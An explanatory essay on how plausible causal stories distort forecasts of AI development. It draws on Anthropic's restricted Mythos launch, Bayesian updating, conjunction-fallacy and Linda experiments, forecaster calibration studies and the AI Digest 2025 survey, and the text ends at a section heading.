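# How plausible causal stories mislead forecasts of AI development

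## Clues, causal stories and probabilities

Forecasting AI development means assigning probabilities to future events, such as a company releasing a certain model by June or a parliament adopting a certain bill. Forecasters rarely see the decisions they are trying to predict. They see a postponed launch or a committee vote, and construct an account of what caused it and what the people involved want. This account is often reasonable, but it is also often one of several that would fit the same facts, and a forecaster who has settled on one can easily end up more confident than the facts allow.

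On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave access to just over 40 organisations instead of the public. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's reason was that the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In testing, it had found bugs in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old bug in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD. Anthropic gave the same reason in the model's system card, the technical document that comes with a release. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about such models, found the risk credible and the delay an acceptable trade-off.

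A second explanation appeared the following week in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*. Anthropic was already short of compute, the chips and data centres that run its models, and opening a bigger model to subscribers on flat monthly plans would have made the shortage much worse. Restricting the model also protected Anthropic's prices and made it harder for rivals to train cheap imitations on its output. The article did not deny that the security threat might be real. Lee (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that the suspicion had grown louder by May, while the company maintained that its motive was purely safety.

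The two explanations account for the restricted launch about equally well. Anthropic offered the chosen organisations up to $100 million in free usage, which favours the safety explanation because it would be odd for a company with no capacity to spare. But this is weak evidence, since 40 organisations with credits may still need far less capacity than the general public would.

Later events did not settle the matter either. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version that hands most risky requests to a weaker model. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's head of product management said better guardrails were the reason, which fits the first explanation. But Anthropic had announced a deal in May for the entire capacity of a SpaceX data centre, more than 300 megawatts, and Fable 5 went on sale at twice the price of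 the company's next-best model, both of which fit the second explanation. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei was still giving safety as the reason in October.

The restricted launch is a *procedural clue*, a visible step by an organisation (such as a changed policy, a delay, a dismissal or a vote) from which a forecaster infers what will follow. The two explanations are *causal stories*, which use causes and motives to link known facts to a future event. A forecaster who believed the safety story in April would have watched for progress on safety filters, and one who believed the compute story would have watched for data-centre deals. The progress and the deals came within a few weeks of each other.

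### When a forecast fails

A *surprise* is an outcome that a forecaster had recorded as unlikely before the event, or a value far from the recorded forecast. For example, if a forecaster had written down in April a 10% chance that the public would get a Mythos-class model before the end of June, the release on 9 June would be a surprise. Feeling astonished is not enough without a recorded forecast, because people misremember what they expected.

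The forecast was not necessarily a mistake, because events that deserve a probability of 10% should happen one time in ten. Someone who makes 50 sound and unrelated forecasts at 10% should expect about five of the events to occur, and has a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one. If none occurred, that would be a sign that 10% had been too high. One embarrassing miss is therefore not enough to show that a forecaster's probabilities were wrong, especially if a critic picked it out afterwards from a long list. The test is how often events happened across all the forecasts the forecaster made at 10%.

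### What a clue is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a clue should move a probability. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% is 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Write H for the hypothesis and E for the clue:

odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*. The formula comes from writing the ordinary Bayes' rule once for H and once for its negation, then dividing the first by the second. The overall probability of the clue, usually the hardest quantity to estimate, appears in both and cancels.

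Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a company will release a model within three months. The company then starts hiring staff for a launch, and the forecaster judges that this hiring is twice as likely if a release is coming as it is if no release is coming. The odds of a release rise from 1 to 4 to 2 to 4, or about 33%, which is a modest increase for a clue that seems to fit so well. To go from 20% to 80%, the forecaster would need evidence that is 16 times as likely if a release is coming, which is a likelihood ratio of 16.

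If the clue is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the forecaster should stay at 20%, no matter how vivid the clue is or how many newspapers report it.

In *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) devised an exercise that gives intelligence analysts all the numbers they need. A detained man belongs to one of four invented tribes, and the analysts know how large each tribe is and how common twelve traits are within it. Two of the tribes, the Conda and the Dengo, make up 30% and 45% of the population, so before any other evidence the odds that he is Conda rather than Dengo are 2 to 3.

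The man is under 40, as are 90% of the Conda. This looks like good evidence until one reads the next column: 90% of the Dengo are under 40 as well. The ratio is 1 and the odds stay put. He also speaks a language called Zimban, which 75% of the Conda speak and only 25% of the Dengo. Here the ratio is 3, and the odds swing to 2 to 1 in favour of Conda. But he has no political affiliation, while 75% of the Conda have one and only 25% of the Dengo do. That is a ratio of one third, and it puts the odds back where they started. (Multiplying ratios like this assumes that the traits are unrelated within each tribe. Two news stories that rest on the same anonymous source would fail that condition badly, and a forecaster should count them as one clue.)

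The missing affiliation counts exactly as much as the language does as evidence. Missing clues are easy to overlook in AI news because outlets don't report on the safety researchers who didn't resign in a given month.

Speaking Zimban is what analysts call a *diagnostic clue*, one that is much more probable under one hypothesis than under its rivals. Visible steps by AI companies are often less diagnostic. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model behave as its makers intend. No incident had prompted the delay, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company had made its stock market debut eleven days earlier. When StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six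 Weeks*, posted the news to the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked whether this was just the natural gap between training runs. A six-week gap alone looks much the same whether it is routine or a deliberate delay. Another commenter noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work. A routine gap would not require those transfers, so if outsiders could confirm them, they would be better evidence of a deliberate delay than the gap itself.

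Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (June 2026) argues more broadly that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety reasons, and that the policies that follow from them keep turning out to be good for its business. If that is right, most of the company's actions are about equally likely whether safety or business motivates them (a likelihood ratio near 1), so they are weak evidence of its motives. Forecasters don't need to settle the motive when both stories give the same probability for the event they are forecasting.

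Where the choice does matter, the hypotheses need careful wording, because the odds form compares a hypothesis with its negation. "Safety" and "compute" could both have been true in April, so neither is the negation of the other. A better hypothesis is that Anthropic would have held Mythos back even with plenty of spare chips. That is either true or false, although outsiders may never learn which.

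The rule also applies to judging forecasters. A reader might think there is an 80% chance that the 10% forecast above was sound, and a 20% chance that the evidence in April supported 50%. The release was five times as probable in the second case, so it raises the odds that the forecaster erred from 1:4 to 5:4, a probability of about 56%. That is reason to trust the forecaster much less, but it is far from proof of an error.

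### Where the first number comes from

The usual starting point for an estimate like the 20% in the hiring example is a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. As an invented example, if companies had held back twenty earlier models and five of those had reached the public within three months, the base rate would be 25%. Forecasting from such a record is called taking the *outside view*. Taking the *inside view* means forecasting from the details of the case at hand, such as how the filters are progressing or what the chief executive said last week.

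Causal stories belong to the inside view and can make it seem more reliable than it is. Each added detail tends to make a story more convincing, even though it can only lower the probability that the whole story is true. But the outside view also has a weakness, because someone has to decide which cases are comparable. Mythos could be classed with a handful of AI models that a company withheld as dangerous, or with thousands of software products that shipped late. The two sets could give very different rates, and calculating those rates doesn't show which set to use.

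A forecaster can combine the outside and inside views with Bayes' rule by taking the prior from the outside view and updating it by the likelihood ratios of the details. The main risk is counting a fact twice. If the comparison set already consists of models that companies held back for safety reasons, the prior already reflects the company's statement that it is worried about safety, so the statement cannot count as new evidence.

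### Keeping score

Judging a series of forecasts requires a scoring rule. The most common is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast scores (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49, if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Some researchers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles all these figures, so scores from different studies are not always directly comparable.

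Under squared-error scoring, where lower scores are better, forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they actually believe. Suppose an event has a 10% chance. A forecaster who states 10% will average 0.09 over many such events. One who states 30%, perhaps to avoid looking foolish if it happens, will average 0.13, and one who rounds down to zero will average 0.10.

The Brier score does not depend on a forecaster's reasons. Two people who gave the June release a 70% chance in April, one because of the filters and the other because of the chips, would both have scored 0.09. A good Brier score over many questions is therefore evidence that someone's probabilities are useful, but much weaker evidence that their causal stories are true.

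### What intelligence analysts worked out

Most of the written procedures for handling causal stories come from intelligence agencies, whose analysts have long had a similar problem. They infer what a government or an armed group intends from incomplete evidence, some of which the other side may have planted. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986 that explain findings from cognitive psychology about how people judge incomplete and ambiguous information. In the foreword, Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the agency, describes the typical failure. Experts build a logically valid forecast on plausible premises, and nearly everyone agrees with it, but it turns out to be completely wrong because it rests on an assumption nobody checked. New information that should have raised doubts was often available,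 but analysts tend to fit it into the model they already have. MacEachin thought that expertise did not protect analysts from this mistake, and that the confidence that comes with expertise could make it worse.

Heuer and others at the CIA developed *structured analytic techniques*, written procedures that make an analyst's reasoning explicit and are meant to reduce bias. The best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), in which the analyst rates each piece of evidence against several hypotheses and prefers the one with the least evidence against it. For years such techniques were largely optional. Then the agencies failed to prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001, and estimated that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no such stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. As Mandel and colleagues recount, the US Congress made structured techniques mandatory in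 the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, and Britain carried out similar reforms after the Butler review of the same year. Training programmes took up the techniques and their number multiplied, but testing lagged far behind. Agencies adopted most of them because they looked sensible and were assumed to be better than nothing.

### How AI differs

Forecasters of AI can borrow these methods, but their material is different, partly because it changes faster. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Mythos 5 in June, had a Mythos 5.1 by September, and was a listed company by the end of November. A base rate from even two years earlier describes firms that had different products and were accountable to different people. The speed also helps forecasters, because many questions resolve within months and they can build a scored record fairly quickly.

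Forecasters also have few precedents. Shortly after Fable 5 came out in June, a US government export-control order forced Anthropic to disable it for all customers. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the release could still have been badly wrong about whether people could use the model a week later, and had no obvious set of past cases to consult. An event's absence from a handful of comparable cases does not justify giving it a probability of zero.

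Outside forecasters of AI depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish, whereas intelligence agencies have satellites, intercepts and informants. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the size, architecture, training data and training methods of the June models as undisclosed. Independent testing can also depend on the company's consent. In September, Anthropic reportedly left the UK's AI Security Institute out of a new model's pre-release testing for the first time, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The likelihood ratio therefore has to account for the company's decision to publish. When a company announces that it has delayed a model for safety, the forecaster has to estimate how probable both the delay and the announcement are under each hypothesis, because a company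 that delayed for some other reason might well have published the same words.

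## Why a detailed story seems more likely than it is

Suppose a forecaster lays out how a company will release its next model by the end of the year. Training will finish on schedule, the model will pass its safety tests, the company will find enough chips to run it, no government will intervene, and the board will approve the launch. The forecaster gives each step an 80% chance if the earlier ones happen. The chance that all five happen is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%.

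Each of the plan's five steps will probably succeed, but the chance that at least one fails is 67%, which leaves only a 33% chance that the whole story comes true.

A release by December is more likely than the 33% chance of this particular story, because it could also happen in other ways. The company might launch with too few chips and ration access, or the board might overrule a failed test. Critics sometimes multiply the probabilities of the steps in someone's forecast and present the product as the chance of the outcome, which makes the outcome seem less likely than it is. AI 2027, a detailed scenario from 2025, has far more than five steps, so events are very unlikely to follow it exactly, but its ending could still come about in other ways.

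The principle behind this is the *conjunction rule*. The probability that A and B both happen cannot exceed the probability that B happens, because every future that contains both of them contains B:

P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A if B is true) ≤ P(B)

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed, with more than 3,000 participants, that most people accept the rule in the abstract but break it in concrete cases.

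### Adding a cause

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that, in 1983, Russia would invade Poland and relations would be completely suspended. The average answers (geometric means, which limit the effect of a few large answers) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The second estimate was more than three times the first, even though two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone.

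They did the same with oil. They gave a 30% fall in American consumption a probability of 0.22%, and the same fall combined with a sharp price rise 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the gap was smaller here because people who imagine a collapse in oil consumption think of high prices anyway, while an invasion of Poland is harder to think of without prompting.

Adding a motive can have much the same effect. Students read about a secretive importer with a smuggling conviction, now under police investigation, and ranked several possible findings by probability. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above the finding that he was a drug addict. When it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. The second version is less probable because it excludes killings for other reasons, such as revenge or self-defence. In other problems,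 Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tended to have this effect if it explained the act reasonably well, seemed fairly likely in itself and was not obvious. Commentary on AI companies is full of such motives. For example, "the company will postpone its next model to avoid a row with regulators before its share sale" is a better story than "the company will postpone its next model", but it is less probable.

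Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the extra cause makes the story seem more likely because people find it natural to judge how strongly a cause would produce an effect, and this judgement shifts their estimate of the probability they were asked for. An invasion of Poland might very well have ended diplomatic relations, so P(break if invasion) is high. People find it hard to keep that high probability out of their estimate of P(invasion and break), which must also account for the small chance of an invasion.

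They tested the idea with an imaginary health survey. 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The researchers then asked about a heart attack in one man and the age of a second, unrelated man, which removed the causal link without changing the individual probabilities. The error rate fell to 29%. So the causal link explains a good part of the effect, but evidently not all of it.

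The two averages in the Istanbul experiment cannot both be right, but the experiment doesn't show whether 0.14% was too low or 0.47% too high, a weakness that matters for forecasting. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual forecaster contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland may have noticed a real danger that the others had overlooked, and given higher estimates for good reason. Neither event happened in 1983, but this doesn't settle which average was wrong, because the events were unlikely at either figure.

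This objection makes the error harder to locate but does not remove it. Forecasters in ordinary life also see only one version of a question, usually the one in that morning's news. If mentioning Poland triples the probability they give to a diplomatic break, their forecast depends heavily on which details they happen to hear.

### Splitting an event into cases

A conjunction error is an extreme form of a more common inconsistency. *Support theory*, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out in 1994, treats a probability judgement as a comparison of evidence. If s(A) is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for A, and s(B) the strength of the evidence for its alternative, then

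judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The way someone describes an event affects which evidence comes to mind. "The model will be late because of a safety problem, a chip shortage or a government order" brings more reasons to mind than "The model will be late", although the shorter description already covers all three. A forecaster might give a 20% chance to a delay and then, when asked separately, give 12% to a delay mainly over safety, 10% to one mainly over chips and 8% to one mainly over a government order. The specific cases add up to 30%, even before counting any other reason. This tendency to give an event more total probability after splitting it up is called the *unpacking effect*.

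Mandel and colleagues cite two experiments from Mandel's 2005 work in which undergraduates forecast terrorism either in general or split into acts by Al Qaeda and acts by people unconnected with it. The specific forecasts added up to an average of 2.4 times the general one. At that ratio, someone who gave an attack a 10% chance would give the two kinds of attack chances that add up to 24%. The British intelligence analysts who did the exercise with the four tribes also showed unpacking effects, even though they had every number they needed on paper.

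Probability judgements become inflated when an event is split into several cases, each of which gets its own attention. People don't assign too much probability in every situation. Support theory implies that judgements of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but in several studies, including one of intelligence analysts by Mandel in 2015, they added up to less.

As with Poland, the arithmetic shows that the estimates contradict each other, but not which one to keep. A forecaster who had forgotten about chip shortages should raise the 20%, while one who had already considered them, and now finds them more vivid, should lower the probabilities of the specific cases until they fit within the 20%.

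### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had political experts consider specific cases much more extensively, and could compare their forecasts with what happened. He started from scenario consultants' claim that imagining a wide range of futures cures overconfidence. The experts worked through detailed scenarios about the break-up of Canada and about the Japanese economy. In *Mind Wide Open*, the economist Bryan Caplan summarises the results, which come from a late chapter of Tetlock's book on expert political judgement.

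Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's total was 158%. Their forecasts also became less accurate, because they had raised their probabilities for things that did not happen.

The scenario exercises most affected the people Tetlock called foxes, especially those who specialised in the country being discussed. Foxes draw on many ideas and are ready to change their minds, whereas hedgehogs explain most things with one big theory. Foxes forecast better in the rest of his research. In these exercises, though, the hedgehogs' habit of scoffing at odd possibilities protected them, while the foxes could see how each one might happen. Caplan infers that it is not very hard to make people too open-minded.

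The fall in accuracy may partly reflect the fact that Canada held together. An exercise that makes people think break-ups are more likely will reduce accuracy when no break-up happens, and might have greatly improved it if Tetlock had run the exercise on the Soviet Union in 1989. The 158% is stronger evidence, because it would have been wrong whatever happened to Canada.

This result is a problem for AI forecasting. Open-minded specialists are best able to imagine how a laboratory's plans might go wrong or suddenly succeed, but spending a long time imagining these outcomes could distort their probability estimates more than anyone else's.

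### Explaining an outcome

The experts in Tetlock's exercises were considering many futures, but explaining just one is enough to make it seem more likely. Koehler reviewed experiments on this in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. Much later, Tešić and Hahn described the finding as consistent.

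*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes the original experiment, which Lee Ross and colleagues ran in 1977. Participants read a psychiatric patient's detailed case history, then explained in writing why some event, such as suicide, might have happened later in the patient's life. They knew the event was hypothetical, but they still thought it more likely than did people who had not explained it. Other researchers found the same effect with elections, sports results, and people's own chances of solving anagrams. In one experiment, the extra confidence in an invented theory was still there a week later.

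A simple account is that explaining an outcome leaves people with reasons in memory that all favour it. Koehler proposed, more specifically, that people explain an outcome by temporarily assuming it is true and asking how well it accounts for the evidence. While doing this, they interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour, look for more supporting evidence, and neglect the alternatives.

Bayes' rule compares how probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false, but people judging a causal story estimate only the first. A forecaster who assumes that Anthropic held back Mythos because it lacked chips will find that the restricted launch, the SpaceX deal and the high price of Fable 5 all fit, without estimating how probable the same events would have been if the company had been worried about hacking. In several experiments, asking people to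 explain the opposite outcome as well reduced the effect, and forecasting methods that use imagined alternatives build on this finding.

In most of these experiments, students explained an outcome that the researcher had picked. Professional forecasters usually pick the outcome themselves, presumably because it already seemed likely, so it is hard to tell how much of their confidence came from explaining it and how much they had before.

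### The argument over Linda

Psychologists have long disagreed about what the best-known conjunction experiment measures. It describes a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most people judge it more probable that she is both a bank teller and an active feminist than that she is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how well Linda resembles the typical member of each group, and that she resembles a typical feminist bank teller much more than a typical bank teller.

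Critics replied that the participants might have been reasoning well about a badly worded question. "Probable" has several everyday meanings, and so does "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party is inviting everyone in either group. If participants read "bank tellers and feminists" the same way, they were right to give a higher number for it than for bank tellers alone.

In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and asked 59 people whether they would rather bet that the sequence RGRRR would turn up or that RGRRRG would. Nobody can win the second bet without having already won the first, yet 63% preferred the second. The extra green made the sequence look more like what a mostly green die would produce. The bets were hypothetical, but people in a related experiment made the same kind of mistake with real money at stake.

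A more damaging criticism was that people make fewer of these errors when they estimate counts instead of percentages. In the health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had heart attacks than for all men who had had heart attacks. When students were asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% made the error, and 11% did so if they also estimated how many were over 55. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued from such results that many supposed biases could disappear when people think in frequencies. Kahneman and Tversky answered that counting helps people notice the rule when they see both questions together, but does not stop them judging by resemblance. When separate groups estimated the number of bank tellers and the number of feminist bank tellers, the estimates for feminist bank tellers were still higher.

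Daniel Kahneman and a critic, Ralph Hertwig, agreed to settle their disagreement with joint experiments, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, asked separate groups how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, or "bank tellers and feminists", or "bank tellers and are feminists". The last phrase is clumsy, but it can hardly mean everyone who is either a bank teller or a feminist. Hertwig predicted that this wording would eliminate the conjunction effect, and Kahneman predicted that it would not.

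The first experiment supported Kahneman's prediction. Hertwig then proposed removing the filler question, which asked how many of the 100 were high school teachers, and the second experiment came out as he predicted. Kahneman proposed including five fillers, and the effect returned. Both agreed that fillers encourage people to compare categories, which makes the effect more likely, but they disagreed about why. Kahneman thought that people who see a single item have time to analyse it. Hertwig pointed out that the fillers had lowered the estimates for plain bank tellers, so a researcher could produce or remove the effect through the choice of fillers.

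Twenty years later Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the study with 1,032 people and no fillers. These are the average estimates out of 100:

| People like Linda who are ... | Mellers and colleagues, one filler | Mellers and colleagues, no fillers | Mellers and colleagues, five fillers | Chandrashekar and colleagues, no fillers |
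|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

In the larger study, the effect appeared with both phrases, so the ambiguity of "and" does not explain it, and removing the fillers does not reliably eliminate it. But Chandrashekar and colleagues also asked about James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family, and found no conjunction effect. Participants estimated that 18 in 100 people like him were Republicans and 15 in 100 were both Republicans and artists. Mellers and colleagues had already found mixed results with James.

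The effect is real, but it depends on the story, and nobody can predict how large it will be for a given forecast about AI. In the health survey, people did much better when they counted cases, and better still when they also estimated how common the cause was. A forecaster can do the same by imagining 100 situations like the present one and writing down how many would include the cause, how many the outcome, and how many both.

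### Are forecasters overconfident?

If causal stories generally made people overconfident, professional forecasters should be overconfident, and the record on that is mixed. Overconfidence is easy to find in the laboratory. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report that people were wrong about 20% of the time when they were absolutely certain of their answers. Tetlock's political experts were also persistently overconfident.

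Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, found instead that working intelligence analysts were underconfident. They took 1,514 forecasts with numerical probabilities from about six years of reports by a Canadian intelligence unit, and had experts establish what had happened. In 94% of cases the forecast was on the correct side of 50%, but the probabilities were too cautious. For instance, when analysts gave events a 75% chance, a figure closer to 90% would have been more accurate. They were more underconfident on harder questions, where laboratory participants usually become more overconfident, and on questions that mattered more to policymakers.

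Analysts have reason to be careful when ministers will read their work. They also had some say over what they predicted, and it may be easy to predict that a country is unlikely to start a war within six months. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague for the coders to score cleanly. When Mandel and Barnes added these back with partial marks, the average Brier score worsened only from 0.074 to 0.090, which is still very good.

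The largest body of evidence comes from a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) covers 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers on 344 questions. On average, the volunteers were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. An hour of training in probability reduced overconfidence from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0 among people who worked alone. Among trained people who worked in teams, it was 0.7 points.

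The teams were told to give reasons for their forecasts, yet they were no worse calibrated than the people working alone, which suggests that giving reasons does not always inflate confidence. But team members were also told to challenge one another, so most of them encountered objections along with their own explanations. The tournament's website required everyone to give a probability to every possible outcome and accepted only a total of 100%, so a total like Tetlock's 158% was impossible. Volunteers also got regular scores, which his experts had lacked.

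Even so, when they declared themselves absolutely certain, as they did in 7.8% of the forecasts, they were right only 84% of the time. That is barely better than the laboratory figure from decades earlier. The worst of these forecasts were made soon after a question opened, when there was still plenty of time for something to go wrong.

None of these studies recorded how far a forecaster relied on a story, so they cannot directly test whether relying on stories makes forecasts worse. The experiments do support the claim that a story raises the probability people assign to the outcome it leads to, but they suggest that this does not always cause overconfidence. If a forecaster was already 85% sure of a release and a good explanation raises that to 97%, the likely result is overconfidence. By contrast, a story that raises the estimated probability of a diplomatic break from 0.14% to 0.47% makes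 the forecaster slightly less sure that relations will survive. That change improves the forecast only if 0.14% was too low.

### When no probabilities are available

Some psychologists think that the emphasis on error misses what stories are for. *Conviction Narrative Theory* (Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett, 2022) starts from decisions made under radical uncertainty, where people cannot list the possible outcomes or give them probabilities. Real burglars cannot multiply a 20% chance of capture by how bad prison would be and compare the result with the expected loot, as a textbook burglar would, because they don't know the chance of capture. Governments in a pandemic lack such probabilities too. The process may be changing, other people's choices may decide the outcome, and there may be no model to calculate from. Johnson and colleagues argue that Bayesian inference is often not even well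 defined in such cases, because it needs precise starting probabilities and a list of hypotheses.

According to the theory, people then adopt a narrative that feels right as an explanation of what they know, use it to imagine what would follow from each option, and choose based on how they feel about those futures. The narrative also helps them stick to a decision over years and persuade others to support it. The head of a toaster company who is thinking of making blenders might see the firm as innovative or as complacent, and each view leads to a different prediction of how the blenders will do. On this account, there is no correct probability calculation to make in these situations, so people who use stories are not failing at one.

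AI development has most of the features on Johnson and colleagues' list. The technology changes quickly, and a few executives and officials can redirect it. Before Fable 5's release, a forecaster listing what might happen to it could easily have left out the export-control order.

The theory only partly supports using stories in forecasting, though. It is about how people choose and commit, and a narrative can be excellent for holding a company together without being true. The invasion of Poland also gave people in Istanbul the feeling that an explanation was right. And the tournament volunteers gave useful probabilities for one-off events that depended on the decisions of a few people, which should be very hard if radical uncertainty were everywhere. Their task was easier because someone else had already chosen the questions, listed the outcomes and set a deadline, usually less than a year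 away. Much of the uncertainty that Johnson and colleagues describe lies in that earlier work.

Tversky and Kahneman warned about scenarios but accepted that they can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. Someone who imagines an export order against Fable 5 has found a question worth asking. To estimate the probability, it is safer to drop the details and ask about the broad event, such as whether customers will lose access to Fable 5 within a month for any reason.

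## Reading clues about what AI companies will do

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts of where AI would stand at the end of 2025. It received 421 usable responses, some with written explanations. The results show how a group that followed AI closely expected companies to behave, and where those expectations led to wrong forecasts.

AI Digest found the respondents mostly through social media and its newsletter, so they were not a cross-section of the public. The research organisation Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, though four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, like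 human extinction. A few were well-known forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra, who came third, and Peter Wildeford, who came 14th.

These were the questions, with the median forecasts and the outcomes:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Level when the survey ran | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = an expert's reference solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
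| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real faults in Python software | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
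| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk level to high | Medium | 40% chance | Void |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The two "later" figures date from December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was still open.

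On the seven numerical questions, respondents could add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On average, about 77% of the ranges did, so the group was not badly overconfident. Coverage varied from 87% on SWE-bench Verified to 58% on revenue. Seven outcomes are too few to say much about calibration, however many people forecast each one.

The revenue forecast was the least accurate. AI Digest gave a starting point of $4.7 billion, which relied on an August figure for OpenAI. The true total at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold, so even tripling the correct figure would have given a forecast that was far too low, at $19.2 billion.

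### Why the Cybench forecast was too low

Cybench has 40 tasks from competitions in which teams look for security holes in software. The fastest human teams took between two minutes and 25 hours, depending on the task. The median respondent expected the best AI score to reach 62% by the end of 2025, but it reached 82%.

After reading the few dozen written explanations, Epoch AI suggested two reasons for the miss. Some respondents had not extrapolated from earlier scores and thought the tasks looked hard. Many others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because these would suggest that their models could carry out real cyberattacks, which would bring unwelcome scrutiny. The best published result would then fall behind what the best models could do.

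Each step of this is reasonable, but the conclusion holds only if every company keeps quiet, along with any outsider able to run the test. Suppose five organisations could publish a high score and each has a 60% chance of staying silent. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stay silent is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8%. The real figure would be higher, because the same fear of scrutiny could keep several of them quiet at once. But a forecaster who imagines one nervous company and applies its motives to the whole industry will still overestimate the chance of silence.

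The story also left out the reasons companies have to publish. A frightening test result can justify a restricted launch, as it did for Mythos in April 2026, and can make a product look powerful. Companies also advertise their precautions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A company that recruits this way has a reason to publish its safety work, including its dangerous-capability tests.

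Much of the error might have a duller explanation, which is that respondents were given an outdated score. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) acknowledge in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they listed the best Cybench score as 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1 model. The median forecast was 27 points above the listed score. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45%, they would have forecast 72%, which would have halved the error. Nobody knows whether they would have reasoned that way, but the outdated score probably caused some of the shortfall.

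It is also an awkward detail for the secrecy story that a government institute, not a company, had produced the missing score.

### When the same kind of story points too high

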